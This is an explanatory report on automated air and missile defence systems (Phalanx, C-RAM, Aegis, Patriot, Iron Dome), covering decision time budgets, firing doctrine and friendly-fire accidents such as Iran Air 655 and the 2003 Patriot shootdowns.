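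A person could do this calculation for two missiles, but the number of possible assignments grows very fast. Four interceptors and three threats give 3^4, or 81, possible assignments if every interceptor must go to a threat. Twenty interceptors and ten threats give 10^20, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years. The count is much lower if all the interceptors are identical, but a ship may carry several types, and each type's chance of a hit varies with the target's position. The general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every large case exactly in a reasonable time.

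Computers therefore look for a good assignment, not necessarily the best one. One method assigns interceptors one at a time, each to the threat where it most reduces the expected surviving value. In the example, the first interceptor goes to the more dangerous missile (a reduction of 7), the second to the other missile (4.2) and the third to the more dangerous one again (2.1), which is the best assignment. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) proposes an algorithm for several weapons that divide the targets among themselves while exchanging little data. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons fired as a second quantity to minimize, since a defender might otherwise use up expensive missiles on cheap drones.

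The answer also goes out of date as the targets move and the ship uses up interceptors. A tracking radar that can follow only one target rules out some assignments until it is free. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) notes that the problem typically requires a solution within a few seconds.

Navies reached the limits of manual work well before modern missile raids. Norcutt (2001), in *Ship Self-Defense System Architecture*, writes that in the early 1960s operators maintained tracks by hand, and accuracy depended on their "interest, dexterity, and energy level". By the late 1960s, better sensors were producing so many tracks that the Navy had to automate much more of the work.

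### Checking the result and firing again

After a shot, the crew or the computer checks whether the track continues. If the target was transmitting and its radar signal stops, that is further evidence that the shot destroyed it. Waiting for this evidence saves ammunition. With interceptors that hit 70% of the time, two fired together stop a missile 91% of the time. Firing the second only if the first misses gives the same 91% but uses 1.3 interceptors on average.

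*Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback*, a 2026 paper on this "shoot-look-shoot" method, considers how to maximise the probability of clearing every threat before a deadline. That aim suits a ship better than minimising the expected value of the surviving threats, because a single missile may sink it. The US Navy similarly sets a required probability of destroying an entire raid for each class of ship, according to Whitely's *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (2001). A defence that stops each missile 90% of the time stops all five missiles in a raid only 59% of the time, so designers want time for a second shot.

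### The time budget

The Earth's curvature hides a low missile until it is fairly close. Allowing for the slight bending of radar waves in the air, the distance at which a radar can first detect an object is about

horizon in km = 4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height),

with both heights in metres. For an antenna at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, it is 27.6 km. Suppose that the ship detects the missile at once, that the crew wants to intercept it 10 km away with a 900 m/s interceptor, and that the radar needs 6 seconds to form a track. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular ship.

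At 300 metres per second, the missile takes 59 seconds to fly from the horizon to the 10 km point. Tracking takes 6 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 11, which leaves 42 seconds for the decision. At 850 metres per second, the missile covers the same distance in 21 seconds, and because the other two steps take as long as before, 4 seconds remain for the decision.

The 6 seconds depend on the radar and on how many detections the software requires before it declares a track. With a radar that looks every 2 seconds, three detections take up to 6 seconds, including the wait for the first. Thomas and colleagues give four detections in seven looks as a typical rule for surveillance, which takes at least 15 seconds with a radar that looks every 5 seconds. For self-defence, they write that a single detection can be enough if the radar measures speed accurately and the object is close and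 approaching fast.

The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects the decision time. For a second shot, the crew needs 5 seconds to judge whether the first one hit, and the second interceptor must still meet the missile at 10 km.

| Situation | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One missile, one shot | 42 s | 4 s |
| Four missiles together, one officer deciding on each in turn | 10 s each | 1 s each |
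| Time kept for a second shot | 20 s | none |
| 15 s to form a track | 33 s | none |

"None" means that an intercept at 10 km is impossible even if the officer approves the shot instantly. A crew facing the faster missile could accept a closer second intercept. If the first shot misses at 10 km and the crew again takes 5 seconds to confirm the miss, a second interceptor fired immediately afterwards meets the missile about 3 km from the ship.

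In 42 seconds, an officer may be able to check whether the track fits a known civil flight and whether the object has answered an IFF query. Thomas and colleagues report that SSDS was designed to send at least three queries just before an engagement when time allowed, because a friendly aircraft's reply can fade for a while. In 4 seconds, a person can do little more than press a button when the computer recommends it. *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, a page from a US Navy training manual, puts the time from detection to engagement at less than a minute, which is roughly comparable to the 42-second case.

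### Deciding before the missile appears

If nobody can consider each missile as it arrives, the commander has to decide beforehand which objects the system may attack. The US Navy calls the instructions stored in the system doctrine. Whitely describes crews entering the settings for semi-automatic and automatic engagement in advance and then monitoring them. In a semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a shot and waits for an operator. A US military specification for ships' manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, also refers to doctrine that crews insert by hand to select the combat system's automatic reactions.

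A stored rule is a list of conditions, all of which a track must meet before the system fires. The one below is invented.

| If the track … | The condition is meant to exclude |
|---|---|
| moves faster than 250 m/s | helicopters, light aircraft, birds |
| is heading to within 1 km of the ship | aircraft flying elsewhere |
| is below 100 m | airliners at cruising height |
| has not answered IFF | friendly aircraft |
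| is in the seaward zone and outside the friendly air corridor | coastal traffic, friendly aircraft with broken transponders |

The commander can limit the rule to certain hours, so it lapses unless somebody renews it. A hold-fire control lets the crew stop further shots at any time, though in the 4-second case they would already have to be watching the right track.

Even this strict rule would permit fire on a friendly jet that returned low and fast, outside its corridor, with a dead transponder. It would also miss a missile that dived from high altitude. Removing the height condition would catch the diving missile, but the rule would then rely on speed, heading and zone to exclude airliners.

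SSDS also required evidence that the object was real. Thomas and colleagues explain that the system gave each track a quality score based on how often random echoes would produce a similar track, and that doctrine set the minimum score for automatic fire. A score of 6 means one false track in a million hours, or about 114 years, and each further point makes false tracks ten times rarer. The Navy required the average time between false engagements to be much longer than the system's expected life.

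This is a strong safeguard against firing at nothing, but it does not protect a real aircraft that the system has misidentified. An airliner returns a large, steady echo and would score well. Whether the system fires at it depends on the other conditions, and their reliability depends on how well the commander guessed what might fly past.

In June 1993 engineers tested an early version of SSDS aboard the USS Whidbey Island. Norcutt reports that it linked seven sensors and three weapon systems, and that it automatically carried out every step from detection to firing as it engaged a towed target and a jet drone almost simultaneously. The trial showed that the sequence worked against two targets, but did not test whether the rules could distinguish an attacker from a stray civilian aircraft.

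Strict rules of engagement can increase a crew's reliance on automatic fire. Whitely retells a fictional battle that the Navy and its engineers wrote to work out what the system would need to do. The ships operate near busy civilian air routes under highly restrictive rules, which leave them little room to react. When an aircraft leaves the civilian traffic and launches missiles, the officers engage in semi-automatic mode, then switch to fully automatic for the last kills. The restrictions protect airliners, but a crew that must wait for proof of hostility has less time to respond.

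Deveraux (2026), in a monograph from the US Army War College, argues that Pentagon policy should define human judgment across the whole engagement process and stop fixating on what an operator can do after activation. That approach makes sense for missile defence, because an officer with 4 seconds to decide can add little to a well-written rule. It also means that an inquiry into a wrongful shot would have to examine who wrote the rule, what they knew about local traffic and when somebody last reviewed it.

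### Three reasons to drop approval of each shot

Engineers have three reasons for letting a weapon fire without a person approving each shot: too little time, too many targets and no communication. Each problem needs a different remedy.

The time available for a decision depends largely on where the sensor is. A ship on its own may have only seconds. If an aircraft at 3,000 metres carries the radar, the same formula puts the horizon for a missile at 5 metres at about 235 km. The crew would then have roughly four minutes to decide about the 850 m/s missile, provided the aircraft could detect it at that distance and send the ship a track accurate enough to use. Thomas and colleagues describe a network that combines radar data from several ships for this kind of purpose.

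Many targets arriving together can overwhelm a crew even when each one is slow. Under the time budget's assumptions, a drone flying at 50 metres per second leaves the ship more than five minutes. If 30 arrive together, one officer has about 11 seconds for each. More officers would help, but they would need to avoid firing at the same drone twice. An officer could also approve a whole group at once, which is quicker, but then nobody would check each member separately, even if the computer had wrongly included a civilian aircraft.

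If the link to the weapon is lost, the operator may have plenty of time and only one target but no way to send an approval. Extra staff and earlier warning do not help, so the force has to restore the link, call off the attack or let the weapon continue on the authority given at launch.

The reason for dropping approval also affects what supervision is still possible. When time or numbers are the problem, a crew can still watch an automatic mode and hold fire if something looks wrong, but nobody can supervise a weapon that has lost its link. A case for automatic defence against fast missiles therefore does not by itself justify an unsupervised attack on a lorry, which may stay in view for many minutes.

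### What machine learning adds

Most of the sequence is still conventional computation. Filters use equations that engineers wrote, intercept points are calculated from the geometry of motion, and stored rules check numbers against limits. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports that the Navy is developing a new SSDS software version with "major changes to engagement doctrine and weapon scheduling algorithms", which leaves open whether any of the new software uses machine learning. Armed forces publish few details of the fire control systems they field, so outsiders cannot rule out machine learning in them.

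Learned software has a clearer role one step earlier, in recognition. A firing rule can use a neural network's label as a condition, for example that the object is an attack drone with confidence above 0.9. The rule remains readable, but researchers have measured overconfidence in recognition software and a loss of accuracy in new terrain, and both problems then affect the decision to fire.

Research on weapon assignment in 2025 and 2026 still relies heavily on optimisation. The 2025 paper on evolutionary algorithms describes a method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines and alters them, and retains the best. The method runs on graphics processors, which are also used to train neural networks, but it searches for an answer to one problem rather than learning from labelled examples. On a standard mathematical test it took 10.2 seconds, while five rival methods took between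 17.7 and 651 seconds. That test is not a weapon-assignment problem, so the times do not transfer directly, but a 10-second search would be too slow for the 850 m/s missile.

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) proposes using a large language model for dynamic assignment, in which interceptors can receive new targets as the situation changes. It also describes a common shortcut in conventional software, which scores each pair of interceptor and target from their motion and the mission's priorities, regardless of the other assignments. The shortcut is fast, but its scores can't account for a third interceptor sent at the same missile adding less than the first.

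Ordinary code could check a language model's proposed assignment by calculating the expected surviving value in a fraction of a second and rejecting any plan that uses more interceptors than the ship has. But these checks cannot detect a wrong input. If the recogniser has labelled an airliner as a missile, both the language model and the conventional optimiser will assign an interceptor to it.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the urgent issue is the use of modern machine learning in a wider range of operations than older, bounded autonomous systems covered. It asks Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements. The distinction between older and newer systems is useful, but the risk also depends on what the learned software decides. Assigning interceptors incorrectly may waste one or let a missile through,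 whereas misidentifying a civilian aircraft can make it a target.

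## Last-seconds defences that fire automatically

Some weapons are designed only to stop a missile, rocket or shell just before it hits. Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are guns that protect ships. The US Army's C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) is a trailer-mounted Phalanx that protects bases, and active protection systems such as the Israeli Trophy shoot at rockets about to strike an armoured vehicle. Crews normally authorise these weapons to fire by switching on an automatic mode, except with C-RAM, where an operator still clears each target.

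Navies began to want such guns after Soviet-built missiles sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in October 1967. Until then, fleets had prepared mainly for attacks by piloted aircraft, according to a former sailor's 2009 account of Phalanx on NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site. *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a US Navy article (Kunstmann, 2025), describes the resulting guns as built to respond automatically, faster than a person can react.

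### One Phalanx engagement

Phalanx combines a six-barrelled 20 mm gun, a search radar, a tracking radar and a computer on one mount. The crew operates it from a panel in the combat information centre, the room where officers direct the ship's weapons, or from a second panel near the gun. A US Navy training course from 2000 describes two main modes. In manual mode, the computer finds and evaluates the target and displays "recommend fire", and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer also opens fire and determines whether it has destroyed the target, but the operator can stop the engagement with a manual override.

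The distances below come from NavWeaps, and the times assume a missile flying straight at the ship at 300 metres per second.

| Distance from the ship | Time to impact | What Phalanx does in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles (18.5 km) | 62 s | The search radar detects the object, and the computer starts a track and compares it with the threat criteria |
| About 5 miles (9 km) | 31 s | The computer confirms the threat and its priority, and the tracking radar locks on |
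| About 2 miles (3.7 km) | 12 s | The gun opens fire |
| 1.5 km | 5 s | The missile comes within the effective range of the older standard round |

An object counts as a threat if it is getting closer, could hit the ship, and is travelling at a speed between lower and upper limits that the operator can adjust. Under the NavWeaps description, the second condition is met if the object could manoeuvre to hit the ship. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cites NavWeaps on this point but describes the condition as whether the object will hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path. A friendly aircraft flying past could meet the NavWeaps condition but not SIPRI's, because it could turn towards the ship at any moment.

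None of the three tests establishes who an object belongs to. Phalanx does not recognise IFF replies, and a fast jet can fly at the same speed as a missile. Crews compensate by keeping the system updated with civilian and friendly flight paths, which SIPRI says they use to define zones where it is safe to fire. A friendly aircraft that strays from its expected path loses that protection.

Once the gun fires, the tracking radar follows both the outgoing rounds and the incoming missile, and the computer moves the gun to close the gap between them. The third round is usually on target, according to NavWeaps. The computer counts the missile as destroyed if it vanishes from the radar or abruptly changes speed and direction as the airframe breaks up. It then moves on to the next threat, and can process up to six at a time. At the highest rate of fire of 4,500 rounds a minute, a full magazine of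 1,550 lasts about 21 seconds.

An operator watching this sequence has roughly 19 seconds between the tracking radar's lock and the first shot. That is enough time to stop the gun if the operator already suspects the track is a friendly aircraft. An operator who only then starts to investigate an unfamiliar track would need an answer from other sensors or officers almost at once.

In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx, the last layer of its defences, to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away in the Red Sea, US officials told CNN. A missile flying at 300 metres per second would cover that distance in about 5 seconds. The distance alone doesn't show whether the Phalanx was in automatic mode, because an operator in manual mode who acted on its recommendation at once could also have fired in time.

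Leaving the gun off is also a risk. In 1987, Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf while the ship's Phalanx gun was in standby. Both missiles hit, killing 37 sailors. According to NavWeaps, Phalanx failed because nobody had turned it on.

Under US Air Force doctrine, the commander in charge of an area's air defence sets the conditions for such engagements, and authority over point defences often passes to the individual services. A ship's commander decides when to activate the system. SIPRI assumes that ship guns usually run in a supervised automatic mode because they are the last line of defence, but it found too little information on rules of engagement to compare systems in detail. The same uncertainty applies to Goalkeeper, which also uses radar and computer-controlled fire to protect the area around a ship.

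### The Jarrett and the Yugiri

On 25 February 1991, off Kuwait, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at a group of American and British warships. The battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. The Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds hit the battleship, according to the US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents*. One went through the thin upper metal of a bulkhead and through a guest berth, but nobody was hurt. A missile from HMS Gloucester destroyed the Silkworm.

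The department attributes the burst to a malfunction "for some reason" and doesn't explain further, perhaps because its investigators were looking into depleted uranium. A chaff cloud drifts with the wind and should fail the speed test, so either the computer miscalculated its motion or something else went wrong. No crew member chose the cloud as a target, and a supervisor has almost no time to intervene in a short burst.

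The second accident happened in manual mode. On 4 June 1996, a US Navy A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri during an exercise west of Hawaii. The ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft and shot it down. Both crew members ejected, and the Yugiri's sailors picked them up. The Spokesman-Review's *War-Game Accident Downs Plane* reported that a Japanese navy official at first suspected a mechanical problem.

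The Japanese inquiry instead blamed the crew. It found that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). It also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake. NavWeaps adds that the A-6 was still within the area the gun could engage.

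The two countries disagreed about the length of the tow cable, which determines how obvious the mistake was. *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* (Newdick, 2021) cites American officials who put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft and a Japanese official who said 100 metres. The A-6 was flying at 340 knots, or 175 metres per second, so the American figure puts the target 23 seconds behind it, and the officer only had to wait. If the target was 100 metres back, it followed by just over half a second, and the exercise would have been dangerous even with a careful officer.

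Gunners had made similar errors before Phalanx existed. The former sailor who wrote the NavWeaps account served on the destroyer USS Halsey Powell in 1967, when its gun director, the device that aimed its guns, locked on to a tow cable during practice and began to follow it towards the aircraft. A shell cut the cable about halfway along. Operators had been warned that the radar tended to do this. Approval for each shot helps only if the approver checks what the radar has locked on to, which the Yugiri's officer did not do.

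### C-RAM keeps an operator because aircraft share the sky

The Army first sent C-RAM to Iraq in the summer of 2005 to defend bases around Baghdad against rockets and mortar shells. By 2008 more than 30 systems were in service in the region, and a spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, said they had defeated 105 attacks. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attacks they failed to stop.

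Rounds that miss at sea normally fall into the water, but on land they may come down on the base or the town next to it. The ship gun fires solid metal penetrators, whereas C-RAM uses explosive rounds that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out. SIPRI notes that C-RAM engages only incoming projectiles, while the ship version can also fire at small boats. It attributes C-RAM's narrower role mainly to the greater danger of hitting the wrong thing on land.

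Helicopters, transport aircraft and drones also fly low over a base, often near the path of an incoming shell. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Centaur Warfighting* (2016) that C-RAM automatically creates no-fire sectors around friendly aircraft. An operator does not aim the gun but still approves each target before C-RAM fires, as a final check that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

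The operator has time for this check partly because a mortar shell flies in a high arc. Ignoring air resistance, a shell that climbs to 750 metres is in the air for about 25 seconds. The radar needs some of that time to form a track, but the operator can check the airspace before the shell comes within the gun's range. A rocket fired from nearby on a flatter path leaves less time.

The operator approves each shot, but the decision is narrow. Few harmless objects follow the path of a mortar shell, so the operator can add little to the computer's classification of the shell as a threat. The operator is more useful in protecting a helicopter that the automatic sectors have missed, though a crowded screen or poor tracking data would weaken that protection.

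### Active protection on vehicles

A tank crew has even less time. A rocket fired from 50 metres away at 200 metres per second arrives in a quarter of a second, about as long as a person takes to press a button in response to a signal they are expecting. SIPRI cites an estimate that a protection system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the launcher is at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, it could stop one launched from within 10 metres.

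These systems detect a projectile with radar, infrared or ultraviolet sensors and use its speed and path to determine whether it is a threat. They then fire small rockets or a blast of pellets to break up the projectile, knock it off course or set it off early. SIPRI found 17 models that work this way, all designed to carry out the whole sequence without human input. The crew switches the system on and can override it or shut it down, but each shot takes a fraction of a second, which is too fast for them to intervene. Published details suggest that Trophy, when mounted on an unmanned vehicle, shuts itself down if the link to the remote operator fails.

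Israel used Trophy on its Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014 and reported losing far fewer armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006. The two wars differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much Trophy contributed. Reports from 2014 said that Trophy caused no civilian casualties, though SIPRI warns that combat experience was still too limited to show how these systems affect civilians and friendly forces.

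A soldier walking beside the vehicle is in danger even when the system works perfectly, because many models use explosive rounds and the rocket they hit may also explode. Better recognition of rockets would not remove this danger. SIPRI reports that it made the US military hesitate to adopt these systems, as did the very short reaction times and possible enemy countermeasures. The crew has to keep people at a distance or switch the system off when they come close, but switching it off leaves the vehicle exposed just as infantry are getting in or out.

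### How many countries field them

SIPRI's 2017 survey remains the broadest public count. It found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. These figures include long-range missile systems, some with a range of 250 km, so they do not show how many countries have last-seconds guns. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS*, an undated page from an American advocacy group, puts the number of allied nations with Phalanx at 24, but this count does not cover Goalkeeper or similar Russian and Chinese guns.

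In 2017, SIPRI listed ten countries that had developed or acquired vehicles with active protection systems. It included the United States, although it said that American forces had never formally fielded one. The US Army has since fitted the Trophy system to some of its Abrams tanks, so SIPRI's account is out of date on at least that point.

### Limits of the case for automatic fire

The usual argument for these weapons is that they fire over short distances, at equipment rather than people, in places with little clutter, and only when their own crew is in danger. US policy exempts some local defences from senior review on similar grounds. The argument is strong when the target is a missile flying at a warship on the open sea, but each part of it has limits.

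The gun can reliably hit a missile only at short range. NavWeaps gives an effective range of about 1.5 km for the older standard round, but the round can travel 5.5 km. A commander who considers only the effective range could overlook a more distant ship that the rounds can still reach, like the Missouri.

An aircraft also counts as materiel, and there may be people inside it. The US Navy's fact file, updated in 2021, lists high-speed aircraft alongside anti-ship missiles as objects that Phalanx engages automatically. Restricting automatic fire to materiel targets therefore does not protect a friendly pilot whose aircraft meets the firing criteria.

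The evidence on clutter is better but covers only part of the problem. In trials aboard USS Bigelow in 1977, Phalanx picked out small missile-like targets near islands despite heavy jamming. The trials were a demanding test of detection, but they did not measure how often the gun would fire at a harmless aircraft. The Jarrett's crew faced a different kind of clutter, which a friendly ship created while defending itself.

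The Stark's losses show that a commander has good reason to switch the system on to protect the crew, but it can endanger other people. A tank's protection system fires towards soldiers outside while the crew sits behind armour, and the Jarrett's gun put sailors on another ship at risk. The commander has to consider these people before activating the system, because there is almost no time to do so when it fires.

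Newer Phalanx versions can also engage small boats, helicopters and drones, many of which are much slower than missiles. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 74 seconds to cover the last 3.7 km, compared with 12 seconds for the missile in the table. With one drone approaching, an operator has time to check the gun's camera image and fire in manual mode, so speed alone cannot justify automatic fire.

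## Ship and ground air defence with a choice of modes

Air-defence missiles with a range of tens of kilometres give a crew more time than a Phalanx gun does, but the airspace they cover also contains airliners and friendly aircraft. Crews can therefore choose how much of an engagement to automate. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can either wait for a person's order before each shot or fire without one. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land and does not fire at those heading for open ground. In most of the well-documented accidents with Aegis and Patriot, a person ordered the shot while believing something false about the target.

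### Aegis

Aegis connects a ship's radars, computers and missile launchers. Paul Scharre, who visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for his book *Army of None* (2018), describes four settings.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and displays them | Choose the target and order the engagement |
| Semi-Auto | Also works out how to hit a track that meets the preset rules | Give the order to fire |
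| Auto SM | Prepares more of the engagement | Give the order to fire |
| Auto-Special | Prepares the engagement and fires | Nothing, but can stop it |

Despite its name, Auto SM needs a person to act before the ship launches a missile. Only Auto-Special is a supervised automatic mode, and it fires only at tracks that meet the rules the crew has activated.

P. W. Singer gives a different list of modes in *Wired for War* (2009): semi-automatic, automatic special, automatic and casualty. In his version of automatic special, people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. In casualty mode, the computer does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. The two lists may describe different versions of the software, or one of them may be wrong. The Navy does not publish its current operating manuals, so a report that a ship was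 in "automatic special" is hard to interpret.

The captain is responsible for the settings and the preset rules, and can delegate the authority to fire to the officer running the combat information centre. A key-operated switch blocks every launch until somebody turns it. Auto-Special is meant for raids that leave no time to approve each shot, but the Navy does not say publicly when a captain should select it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often American ships used it during the fighting in the Red Sea.

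### Patriot

A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several launchers. It has two modes, described in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on the system for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the battery fires unless the operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

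Engineers adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly objects fly there, and in a nuclear war its users would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot covers the lower air, where friendly aircraft are common. Hawley mainly criticises its automatic mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the computer's logic during an engagement.

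When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because Patriot now had to stop ballistic missiles. A missile descending at 1,500 metres per second covers 30 km in 20 seconds. Hawley considers such engagements too fast and complex for a person to take part in directly. He thinks Patriot's apparent success in 1991 made the Army complacent about relying on automatic mode.

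A crew cannot choose its rules freely. Patriot batteries belong to the Army, but the Air Force decides when they may engage. After two Patriot accidents in 2003, the Air Force withdrew even their authority to fire in self-defence and required specific permission for each engagement. This protected friendly aircraft but, in Hawley's view, made Patriot effectively unusable in combat, because a ballistic missile would often arrive before permission was given. The Air Force still controlled Patriot engagements in 2017. Public sources do not show how commanders have since divided the authority to engage aircraft and the authority to engage ballistic missiles.

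### Iron Dome

Israel has used Iron Dome since 2011 against rockets and shells, and later against drones. Its radar tracks a rocket, and a computer predicts where it will land. If that point is outside the areas the battery protects, the battery does not fire. Patriot crews can make a similar choice. A US spokesperson told Arms Control Today that American forces in 2003 did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land (*Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*).

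The prediction is possible because an unguided rocket coasts once its motor stops. Without air resistance, a rocket launched at speed v and an angle of 45 degrees travels

range = v² / g,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 400 metres per second, it flies for 58 seconds and lands 16.3 km away. A 1% error in the measured speed moves the predicted landing point by about 330 metres, which could be the difference between a field and a street. Further radar measurements reduce the error but use up the time for interception, so engineers have to draw the protected area with a margin. A guided missile or a drone can turn towards a town late in its flight, and the formula then gives little help.

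Accounts of the operator's role in Iron Dome differ. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), describes a computer that recommends a response and an operator who must decide almost immediately whether to fire. Some press accounts also describe a fully automatic mode. Israel has not published who may select such a mode or under what conditions.

The filter itself makes a decision in either case. If the computer wrongly predicts that a rocket will land in a field, the operator may never receive a recommendation to approve. The opposite mistake wastes interceptors. In March 2018 Iron Dome launched about twenty interceptors after its sensors mistook machine-gun fire from Gaza for rockets. Nobody died, partly because no friendly aircraft was in the way. A landing prediction does not identify an aircraft, and in 2021 an Iron Dome battery shot down one of the Israeli army's own drones.

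### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in and near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Military aircraft also used the Bandar Abbas airport. The ship's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered two missiles fired at it. All 290 people on board died. They came from six countries, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989).

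Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with recordings of the Aegis data. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and answering IFF queries with a civil code. Several crew members had reported that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up.

One operator also reported a military IFF code that the crew associated with F-14s. The inquiry concluded that he had probably left his equipment querying the area around the airport after the airliner had moved on, so a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply. Aegis had the airliner's position right, but the operator attributed another aircraft's reply to it.

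The altitude error has no agreed explanation. Fogarty thought that stress may have played a significant part, and that crew members unconsciously fitted what they saw to the attack they expected. Some later analysts point to a change in track numbers. The ships' data network had given the airliner a new number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft descending far away, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received the American aircraft's altitude. Such a mistake was harder to notice because the large screens did not show altitude, and an operator had to compare successive figures on a smaller panel to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

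Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, which is more time than most crews under missile attack would have. The airliner did not answer his crew's radio warnings. Singer writes that the ship was in semi-automatic mode, and the inquiry leaves no doubt that the captain approved the shot.

### Two Patriot accidents in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units carried out eleven engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two friendly-fire engagements killed three airmen. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army considered the 18% friendly-fire rate unacceptable.

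The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria were broad because they were meant to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have.

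IFF failed on both sides. Patriot's equipment for the encrypted code was working, but the Tornado sent no reply, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could also have queried a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without that equipment, the crew saw only part of the air picture and depended on a neighbouring battery's radio link. The Ministry of Defence calls this "autonomous" operation, a term that here means the battery was cut off from its headquarters and does not describe its firing mode.

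The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched the missile in what they took to be self-defence. The Cove's *Lessons learned*, an Australian Army article, gives three minutes as the time from the aircraft's classification to its destruction, though the two periods may start at different points. The British board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was changing. But the US Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement.

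The second accident killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, near Karbala on 2 April. Two accounts of it differ on whether anyone ordered the launch. According to the US Central Command summary in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook his F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

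Hawley instead describes a false missile track that investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference in the radar. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before firing, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. When the false track appeared, the officer directing the battalion ordered "bring your launchers to ready", meaning that crews should prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

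IFF could not have exposed a false track like this, because no transponder was at that position to reply. If the same interference had affected both radars, the agreement between batteries was also weaker evidence than the operators thought. Neither account explains what White's own IFF was doing. An Army board thought the officer should have stopped the engagement after launch, and it recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this hindsight. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

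The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks. But only nine ballistic missiles threatened defended areas, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that possible encounters with friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If every sortie had passed every unit once, there would have been 2.46 million encounters, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three false targets. Most aircraft never came near most batteries, so the true error rate was probably higher.

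Hawley's 2007 report notes that operational tests had already shown Patriot misclassifying aircraft, but developers did not fully correct the faults and trainers did not teach crews about them. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of their skills in following other air traffic had "atrophied".

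The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control. The Army then began training crews to question the computer's classification and increased oversight of decisions to engage. Hawley still saw similar errors in later software tests, especially when events departed from the script.

### The Gettysburg

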